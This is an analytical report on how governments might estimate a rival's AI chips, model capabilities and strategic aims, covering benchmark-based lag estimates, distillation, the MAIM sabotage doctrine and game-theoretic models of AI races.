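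Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in his newsletter *Import AI 398* (2025) that DeepMind found a way to train models across separate data centres with about 100 times less bandwidth. This reduces the need for one vast site and weakens the case for monitoring only the biggest data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Each group would use about 5 MW by Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion, a size that Clymer's sample did not cover. A searcher could find one group without realising that it was part of a much larger training run.

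Spreading the chips out also gives searchers more sites to find. If each of 20 sites has an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one is about 64%. At 2% each, it is about 33%. Finding one site could lead searchers to the others if they share a supplier or a manager. The sites must also send data to each other, so signals intelligence might have more traffic to intercept than at a single data centre, though DeepMind's result suggests that this traffic could be modest.

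Scher and Thiergart think that, without an agreement restricting AI development, the largest training runs will probably stay in a few large data centres. Distributed training is therefore more of a problem for enforcing a ban than for estimating a rival's ordinary commercial work.

It is also one reason they prefer to track chips rather than search for buildings. Spreading 100,000 chips across 20 halls doesn't change their number, and only a few companies make them. But a count helps only if it is accurate enough. Epoch's range for smuggled chips alone spans more than a million H100-equivalents, so a hidden cluster of 100,000 would fit easily within it.

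The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, thinks that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips under a deal by using customer records and the visibility of large data centres, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. A reader comment on the group's post *Additional Research for Plan A* quotes an 80% range of 0.1–1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the deal.

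With a world stock of about 19 million H100-equivalents, that range would be 19,000 to 266,000. The group's members disagreed about the modelling and say their uncertainty is substantial. The figures assume competent American enforcement under the deal, so an intelligence service searching without the rival's cooperation would probably miss more.

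## Judging the capability and direction of a rival's AI development

Even a complete count of a rival's chips would not show how good its AI models are or what it wants them for. The capability of Chinese models is easier to judge than that of Soviet missiles was, because leading Chinese developers publish the parameters, or weights, of many of their models. Anyone with enough chips can download and test these "open-weight" models.

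### From test scores to months

Testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, combines the results of several benchmarks into one measure of ability. In April 2026, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, programming, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested (CAISI, 2026).

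The method comes from exam marking and treats models as students. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. On the scale CAISI uses,

P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(θ − δ)/400))

CAISI fits estimates of ability and difficulty to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting the five fields equally. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solved a task 20% of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 78% of the time.

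CAISI converted the score into a lag by finding when the best American models were at DeepSeek V4's level. The closest match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. The American frontier had therefore gained about 460 points in eight months, or 58 a month. At that pace, the stated error of 28 points in DeepSeek V4's score changes the lag by only half a month.

The choice of tests matters much more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier.

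| Assessment | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests, as CAISI reads them | The same model | About 2 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
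| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |

The GLM-5.2 figures come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which rates the model as comparable to GPT-5.2 overall and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in hacking. The figures in the next row come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

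Some of these lags differ because they cover different skills or periods. A model can be closer to the frontier in hacking than in abstract reasoning, and an average since 2023 includes years when China was further behind. Epoch AI's figures also come from its own index, which combines a different set of benchmarks.

The estimated lag can vary widely even for one model on one index. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, a score of 144.6, with a range of 141.0 to 147.2. OpenAI's o3 had passed 144.6 more than seven months earlier. If the true score were 147.2, the closest American match would be xAI's Grok 4, which is less than five months older. If it were 141.0, the lag would be at least ten months.

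The measured gap also depends on the date of the measurement. Suppose a rival releases a model every six months, and each one matches an American model that is four months old. The rival is four months behind on release day and ten months behind just before its next release, with an average of seven. Analysts who measure only after impressive releases will underestimate the gap.

The reaction to Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows the effect. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an assumed American lead of 6 to 12 months might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said China had caught up in frontier AI, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with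 US* (2026) reports that K3 then ranked third in the world on an independent index but was ninth by mid-September.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release, tested K3's hacking ability on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, but never managed to run its own code on the target. The strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

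The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is better evidence of the gap. The network had no active defenders, who would have made the attack harder for every model.

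These results make it hard to argue that K3 had caught up in every field. But they show only roughly how far behind it was, even in hacking, because the overall estimate of its hacking ability relied on the browser benchmark alone.

A gap in percentage points can be even harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the best Chinese models were 3% behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. That gap could represent a few weeks or many months of progress, depending on how fast scores on the test are rising. Near the top of any test, models of different ability get similar scores. Under CAISI's formula, if DeepSeek V4 solved a task 95% of the time, GPT-5.5, a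 much more capable model, would solve it 99.6% of the time.

By late November 2026 the gap seemed to be growing again. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Anthropic had already released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

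### Training for the test

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on a benchmark's questions, deliberately or because the questions have spread across the internet. Non-public tests are harder to prepare for. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 and the American model Opus 4.6 fit this explanation:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME, public mathematics problems | 97% | 92% |
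| SWE-Bench Verified, public programming problems | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench, non-public programming tasks | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public reasoning puzzles | 46% | 63% |

The two programming tests are the most useful comparison, because V4 was 5 points behind on the public one and 16 behind on the non-public one, PortBench. The wider gap may reflect V4's prior exposure to the public questions. But PortBench also involves a different task, rewriting a whole program in another language, and V4 may be worse at that. A tester could separate the two explanations by writing new questions in the style of the public benchmark. If V4's score fell much more than Opus 4.6's, prior exposure would be the more likely cause.

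Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, about the same as DeepSeek V4, so PortBench does not account for its shorter overall lag.

CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer, and outsiders can't inspect its non-public questions. But it committed to its benchmarks for V4 before seeing the results, and it reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it was running the models properly. That check is important because small choices can change a score. For example, GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse in mathematics without a prompt Z.ai supplied.

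Officials can also be slow to publish. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but indecision at the Commerce Department delayed publication of the results for months. Because models are improving so quickly, the results may have been out of date by the time policymakers saw them.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

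Public tests compare only the models that testers can reach. If each country's developers hold their best models back for some time before release, then

internal lag = public lag + American delay − rival's delay

If the public lag were seven months, and American developers released their models after three months and Chinese developers after one, the internal lag would be nine months. If the Americans waited one month and a Chinese developer hid its best model for six, the internal lag would be two months. Both delays are secrets in Nye's sense, because the developers know them.

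Chinese developers are competing for users, so they are unlikely to delay releasing ordinary products for long. This competition would not prevent a state from running a separate secret programme. Chip estimates can put an upper bound on the size of such a programme, but they can't rule one out, because a single 100 MW site could supply about 60 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-V3. To detect one, an analyst would need an inside source, or signs such as a team of well-known researchers who no longer release anything.

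Some observers try to fill this gap with national statistics. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that these observers often mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for usable capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for a lack of chips.

On talent, Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, of whom 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. This is good evidence against a mass return to China, but the study does not cover researchers who never left China. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. An analyst could take this as a sign of weakness or as evidence of how much a small team can do.

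### What DeepSeek's training cost

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators compared it with the entire budgets of American developers.

The chip-time figure itself is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's H800 chips have a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so that much chip time could supply at most about 10²⁵ FLOP. The run would have used roughly a third of that maximum, which is a normal share.

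But the $5.6 million figure covers only the final run. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history, so treating $5.6 million as the cost of the whole effort would understate it by a factor of about 100. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released half a year before V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Compared on the same basis, V3 was only several times cheaper.

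The misreading could lead a government to conclude either that a rival with a tiny budget posed no threat, or that export controls on chips were pointless because the rival needed hardly any chips.

Prices to customers have a similar problem, because a company in a price war may sell below cost. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China's AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, but it could compare only the prices developers charge.

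### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it very many questions, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models, The Korea Times reports. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes distillation as an attack that aims to capture a model's outputs and reasoning. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware.

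The agencies' accusation does not show how much distillation contributed. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange contained 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the total would be about 48 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 300 times as many. Copying on this scale could not replace initial training on general text, but it could matter a lot in later stages, when developers use much less data to teach a model to reason and carry out tasks.

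A test score is as valid for a distilled model as for an original one, and a distilled model that can break into a network is just as dangerous. But distillation changes the forecast of a developer's progress, because a developer that depends on another's models may slow down when it loses access to them.

Distillation may also leave a model weaker in some areas than in others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in hacking. That would make sense if American models' safeguards had blocked answers about hacking, leaving little to copy. But Moonshot may have put less effort into K3's hacking ability, and the public test results fit either explanation.

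Later developments may provide better evidence. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, so Chinese developers' lag should grow if they had depended heavily on copying. But Washington also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries, and Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. A longer lag could therefore come from either change. Comparing developers that rented chips abroad with those that did not would help to separate the two effects.

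### Signs of direction

Analysts can learn little about a rival's aims for AI from what its models can do. The rival may be preparing for military use, deploying AI throughout its economy, or trying to build superhuman AI, meaning systems better than people at almost all mental work. A large country can do all three, and may use the same model for each. Analysts should therefore ask which aim gets scarce resources when the three compete.

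Budgets are limited evidence of a rival's aims, because announced spending is often only planned and a data centre can serve any of the three aims. Money tied to a particular use is more informative, such as a payment to adapt a model for a weapon or a subsidy for hospitals that buy AI services.

Procurement notices are more specific. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk and two colleagues at Georgetown University found 343 AI contracts among about 66,000 public purchase records of the Chinese military from 2020. The contracts showed which tasks interested buyers, but not whether the products worked or what the military bought in secret. According to a recent report by the Center for a New American Security, published in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but limits on energy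 use and response time have so far prevented wide deployment. Repeat orders and training courses for soldiers would be better evidence of use than a first purchase.

Detailed job descriptions can show whether a developer is focused on deploying AI or on getting AI to improve itself. Deployment needs sales staff and people who know factories or hospitals, while a developer pursuing self-improvement would hire researchers to automate experiments. But the most important team may have only a few dozen members and never advertise its jobs.

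Publications show what researchers are working on, and a sudden fall in their number can reveal that a subject has become sensitive. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He rightly suspected a secret bomb project and wrote to Stalin. This inference is much weaker in AI, because companies also stop publishing to protect their profits. Suppose a developer in a secret state project has a 60% chance of publishing less, and an ordinary commercial developer has a 50% chance. A fall in publications would then raise the probability of a secret project from 50% to only about 55%.

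How a rival allocates its chips is probably the best indicator of the direction of its AI development, because chips being used to serve customers aren't available for experiments. A rival that uses most of its chips to serve users is giving priority to deployment, while one that limits customers' use to free chips for research is probably aiming for more capable models. Satellites can't observe this split, so the evidence would have to come from customers, cloud contracts or insiders.

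Analysts also need to choose their categories of compute use carefully. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training, the initial training on general text, used 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 but would use only 7% by late 2026. SemiAnalysis expected the share used for later training to rise from about 5% to 55%. An analyst who looked only for large pre-training runs would wrongly conclude that the two companies had lost interest in improving their models.

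### The dispute over China's aims

Kyle Chan and others think that China's main aim is to apply AI throughout its economy. Official texts strongly support this view. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI development should be oriented towards applications. Four months later the government's "AI Plus" plan set targets for the use of new AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Such targets give local officials a reason to promote AI in factories and public services, but little reason to pay for research whose benefits may be many years away.

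Others point to the developers' stated goals. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described artificial general intelligence as the company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it only a starting point on the way to artificial superintelligence. The last stage in his account is AI that improves itself and surpasses people. Alibaba has the money to pursue this, but Wu also has a business reason to say it, since a grand vision helps to attract cloud customers and staff.

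The two views can both be right if the government sees AI mainly as a way to raise productivity while the companies it regulates work on something much more ambitious. The disagreement is then about how far Beijing would support or restrain the companies if self-improving systems seemed close. Perhaps nobody knows yet, including Xi, which would make the question a mystery in Nye's sense.

China's present behaviour is also hard to interpret because it has so few chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy. The current allocation of chips is consistent with either explanation, so an analyst could watch what happens whenever supply improves, for example when Huawei increases production. If the focus is a preference, the extra chips should go mostly to applications, but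 if it is a response to the shortage, they should go to larger training runs and experiments.

### The United States as Beijing might see it

Chinese analysts could use the same indicators to support any of the three conclusions about the United States. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which suggests military use. But the combined maximum of $800 million was about 1% of what Microsoft alone spent on AI that year, which suggests that business matters far more.

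A drive for superhuman AI is at least as easy to find in American texts as in Chinese ones. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and Meta named a division Superintelligence Labs. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence. A Chinese analyst might mistake this advice for American policy.

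Amodei wrote in September 2026 that part of slowing AI development safely is to "keep democracies’ AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". As Qian explains, Amodei wants the lead so that democracies have room to slow down. To Beijing, the sentence could look like a plan for permanent superiority. The Chinese introduction to the translated report on Huxiu similarly argues that American security warnings ultimately serve to lobby for measures to suppress China.

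American developers also publish less than they used to and hire former intelligence officers. Both facts would fit a secret military project, but competition and fear of spies explain them well enough. Western analysts who find those explanations convincing should give quiet Chinese companies the same benefit of the doubt, unless they have other evidence. They should also be careful about treating companies as arms of the state. Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon, yet in February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Chinese companies have less freedom to refuse openly, but their aims may still differ from Beijing's.

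| Indicator | If military use has priority | If deployment has priority | If superhuman AI has priority | Risk of being misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Money to adapt models for weapons and command | Subsidies for users | Large research clusters with few customers | High; plans may never become spending |
| Procurement notices | Repeat military orders | Orders from hospitals, factories and local governments | Few public notices | Medium; secret orders are missing |
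| Hiring | Engineers with security clearances | Sales staff and industry specialists | Researchers who automate AI research | Medium; key teams may be small |
| Fall in publication | Likely in sensitive fields | Likely for commercial reasons | Likely for research methods | Very high; all three predict it |
| Chip allocation | Separate military systems | Most chips serve users | Most chips run training and experiments | Low with inside records; high from satellite images alone |
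| Leaders' texts | Stress on battlefield advantage | Targets for adoption | Support for self-improving systems | High; leaders write for an audience |

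## Making decisions on an uncertain estimate

Officials who agree on what a rival is probably doing can still disagree about how to respond. Suppose intelligence agencies estimate a 20% chance that a rival has a secret project to gain a decisive lead in AI. The government can wait and keep watching, negotiate limits, race to stay ahead or attack the project. The harm each choice could do depends on whether the project is real.

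| Choice | Cost if the bid is real | Cost if it isn't | Expected cost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Negotiate | 60 | 5 | 16 |
| Race | 50 | 10 | 18 |
| Attack | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With these invented costs, the government should negotiate. But different beliefs about the costs would justify each of the other choices, even if the estimate stayed at 20%.

- If the rival would cheat on any agreement, negotiating would cost 100 when the bid is real, and racing would be cheapest.
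- If the rival's lead would soon fade, so that the first three costs in the middle column were only 40% as large, waiting would be cheapest, at 8.
- If losing were five times as bad, attacking would be cheapest, at 40 against 58 for racing. This assumes that the attack works and doesn't start a wider war.

Experts disagree most about how bad losing the AI race would be. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country that reached artificial general intelligence first could not count on destroying a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or blocking a nuclear attack. If he is right, a rival's lead is much less likely to threaten a nuclear power's survival, and the case for attacking the rival is weak.

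### Preventive war without proof

A preventive war is an attack on a rival before it grows stronger. Scholars have often thought that a large, rapid shift in power caused by economic growth was enough to start one. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, reply that most such shifts come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. Their argument has four steps:

1. If a rival can see the investment, it can threaten to attack before the investment pays off. The state therefore doesn't invest, and there is no war.
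2. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish in secret and present its rival with a fait accompli.
3. The rival knows this, so a lack of evidence doesn't reassure it.
4. The rival may then attack without conclusive evidence.

Suppose a state would gain 50 from finishing a weapon in secret and lose 100 if its rival caught it and attacked. With an 80% chance of detection, it should expect to lose 70 by building the weapon. With a 30% chance, it should expect to gain 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5. Detection therefore doesn't have to be certain to deter the state, but in this example the chance of detection has to be at least one in three.

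Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the state got the weapon and 20 by fighting a preventive war. The rival should attack if it sees more than a 20% chance that the weapon programme exists. If it attacked whenever the chance was just above 20%, almost four in five of its attacks would hit a state with no programme. If it would lose only 10 from war, it would attack at just above 10%, and almost nine in ten attacks would be mistakes. A rival that would lose less from war therefore has reason to attack on weaker evidence. The invasion of Iraq is an example of a mistaken attack, because Iraq had ended its nuclear programme 12 years earlier.

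AI fits this argument only in part. Companies buy chips to make money, so a country's power may grow through ordinary business, without any government decision. A threat of war might deter a secret state project but could hardly stop an economy from growing. The same data centre can serve a business or a state project, so even a clear view of every building would not provide the transparency that keeps the peace in the argument's first step.

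### Two Moonshots

RAND, an American research organisation, has used exercises to see how people make such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first received American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI, and that it wanted direct government support.

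According to RAND, the players played senior officials on a National Security Council committee and made recommendations to the President. Girven, writing for the RAND centre behind the exercises, says the wider series has involved policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Its 52 two-hour sessions totalled more than 1,400 player hours, an average of about 13 players per session. If Two Moonshots was typical, about 80 people took part in its six runs.

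The players had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company's claim was true. They wanted the government to understand advanced AI at home and abroad and be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. They also wanted a framework for working with the companies. Many recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

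Players with the same intelligence recommended very different policies. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up America's, while players more concerned about safety were willing to trade some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected AGI to give its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. As in the opening example, much of the disagreement was about the consequences of being wrong.

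An exercise like this can show what officials might need to know, but it can't prove what a real President would do. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND wrote the crisis, the players risked nothing, and two hours is hardly enough time to check a source. Even if all six groups had made the same choice, the share of similar groups that would make it could be as low as about 60%.

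Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games of another exercise, Intelligence Rising, and conclude that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial. With more games, the results are less likely to be due to chance. But they could still reflect the designers' assumptions about how AI develops, which would be the same in every game.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

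In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states use the threat of sabotage to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data, at the time. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

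Under MAIM, a state would first spy on a threatening project and could then escalate through several kinds of attack:

- covert sabotage, for example by insiders or hackers who quietly spoil the training data or the model;
- open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants;
- physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider probably unnecessary;
- wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

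Some analysts argue that states would have reason to act against a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the rival could control the system. An uncontrolled system could endanger everyone, and a controlled one could let its owner dominate other states. The rival would also find the project hard to protect, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and hackers and insiders could still reach it.

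The proposal depends on detecting a rival's bid in time. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that AI systems doing all the research could fit a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, if an intelligence service took three months to notice, the rival would already have made progress that would once have taken two and a half years. The service would also need to learn what the rival's chips were doing, which it couldn't tell just from finding the data centre.

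Sarah Kreps argues in her essay that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. She thinks a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous because it leads developers to neglect safety. If Kreps is right, MAIM could prolong the most dangerous period, since it aims to postpone superintelligence.

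It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that AGI's arrival may be neither a single event nor observable. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an attack if any rival believes that a project poses an unacceptable risk. A nervous state might therefore attack a project that its owner considers routine.

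The threat could also make conflict more violent. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a deterrent, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable. MAIM gives states a reason to make their projects more resistant. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, lists hardening and concealing AGI facilities among the ways a state could discourage attacks on them.

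Secret sabotage may also fail to deter a rival because large training runs break down often enough that the rival could easily mistake it for an ordinary fault. But if the saboteur proves that it has access, the rival can cut off that access. A state that instead mistakes an ordinary breakdown for sabotage could retaliate for an attack that never happened.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They propose greater transparency into data centres and want states to explain in advance how they would escalate. They also want data centres to be far from cities and states to agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

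These measures could limit the damage from a clash, but they do less to reveal a secret bid, because a state planning one has little reason to open the relevant building to outsiders. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list surveillance of rival projects and defining thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no permanent solution. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

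### When racing is rational

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, use game theory to examine when two countries should speed up. Each country chooses a steady or an accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the steady country still has a chance x of getting there first. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk of disaster. Accelerating is the best choice whatever the rival does if

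(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left side is 16. The table gives one country's expected payoff at two levels of risk.

| What the countries do | If c = 10 | If c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep a steady pace | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 66 | 46 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

At c = 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating but both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. At c = 30, a country should keep a steady pace if it expects its rival to do the same, and accelerate if it expects the rival to accelerate. An estimate of the rival's intentions can then determine whether to accelerate, because accelerating is better only if the chance that the rival will accelerate is above 1 − 16/30, or about 47%.

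This result depends on the assumption that a second country's acceleration adds no danger. If that acceleration raised the cost from 30 to 50, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 10 by joining the race and 14 by staying out. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and agree about the benefits and risks, which intelligence services can hardly take for granted.

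In a repeated version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round. Suppose c is 10, so that racing would be rational in a single round. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, and the chance of arrival is 10% per round, both can keep a steady pace as long as it brings at least 0.67 more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 50%, that minimum rises to 6. Intelligence that AGI is close can therefore make restraint harder to sustain even if neither country's intentions have changed.

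*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models games in which the United States and China have the option of sabotage. In the first game, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation may become possible once the model includes accumulating risks such as misuse and loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will restrain both sides, whereas in Root's first game both sides choose sabotage. The payoffs in both RAND papers are assumptions, so neither paper shows which outcome is more likely in practice.

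### Assuming the worst

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that governments often see the forces behind a crisis but fail to plan for its most difficult form. Their examples include the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They want officials to plan for AI crises while remaining humble about how the technology will develop. Such planning would have helped in 1949, when the first Soviet bomb came years earlier than American analysts expected.

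But officials can go further and treat the worst case as the estimate. In the game with c = 30, a government that sees a 30% chance of its rival accelerating should keep a steady pace. If it treats the 30% as a certainty, it will accelerate. A rival that notices will accelerate too, leaving both with 30 instead of 60. Each government can then cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right to assume the worst.

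The missile gap shows how far off the worst case can be. The highest American forecast of Soviet launchers in 1960 was more than five times what the agencies expected about a year later. A government that built enough missiles to match that forecast would have given Moscow a good reason to build more.

Worst-case planning is safest when the preparations are cheap and don't threaten anyone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making AI systems and the infrastructure around them more resilient and keeping options open, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Fixing software flaws and protecting power stations would help against almost any attacker. But the strategy also includes countermeasures against a rival's AI-enabled forces, and these could look threatening. Officials deciding on missiles, sabotage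 or a crash programme need an unbiased estimate of how likely the threat is, because acting on a false alarm could provoke it.

### What a usable estimate gives

Jeffrey Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, writes that the most important judgements in international politics also tend to be the most subjective. A single precise probability for a rival's secret AI project would hide that subjectivity, so analysts should give a range. With the values in the first table, waiting has the lowest expected loss below about 11%, negotiating from there to 33%, racing from 33% to 75%, and attacking above that. A range of 15–30% therefore supports negotiating, while a range of 20–50% is too wide to decide between negotiating and racing.

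A decision-maker also needs to know how much warning time is left. Suppose a bid will take 18 months and the first signs appear after six. If analysts then need three months to confirm them, officials two to decide and engineers nine to respond, the response will be two months late. The government must either find a faster response or begin preparing before the evidence is conclusive. CNAS recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds, which could reveal the first signs sooner.

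Finally, analysts should name the next observation that would change the choice. If the probability of a bid is 20%, an observation would have to be more than twice as likely with a real bid as without one to justify moving from negotiating to racing. Suppose a rival making a bid has a 60% chance of taking chips away from its customers within six months to use them for research, and a rival not making one has a 15% chance. If analysts see this happen, the probability of a bid rises to 50% and the government should race. If they don't see it, and would certainly have seen it had it happened, the probability falls to about 10% and waiting becomes the best choice.

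## Adding verification that the rival agrees to

A government's choice between negotiating and racing could depend on whether its rival is moving chips from serving customers to research, but an intelligence service working alone would rarely be able to tell. Satellites can show that a data centre is running but not what it is being used for, and an agent inside might know, but only for one site. Inspectors could check much more if the rival consented.

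### What agreed measures would check

| Measure | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
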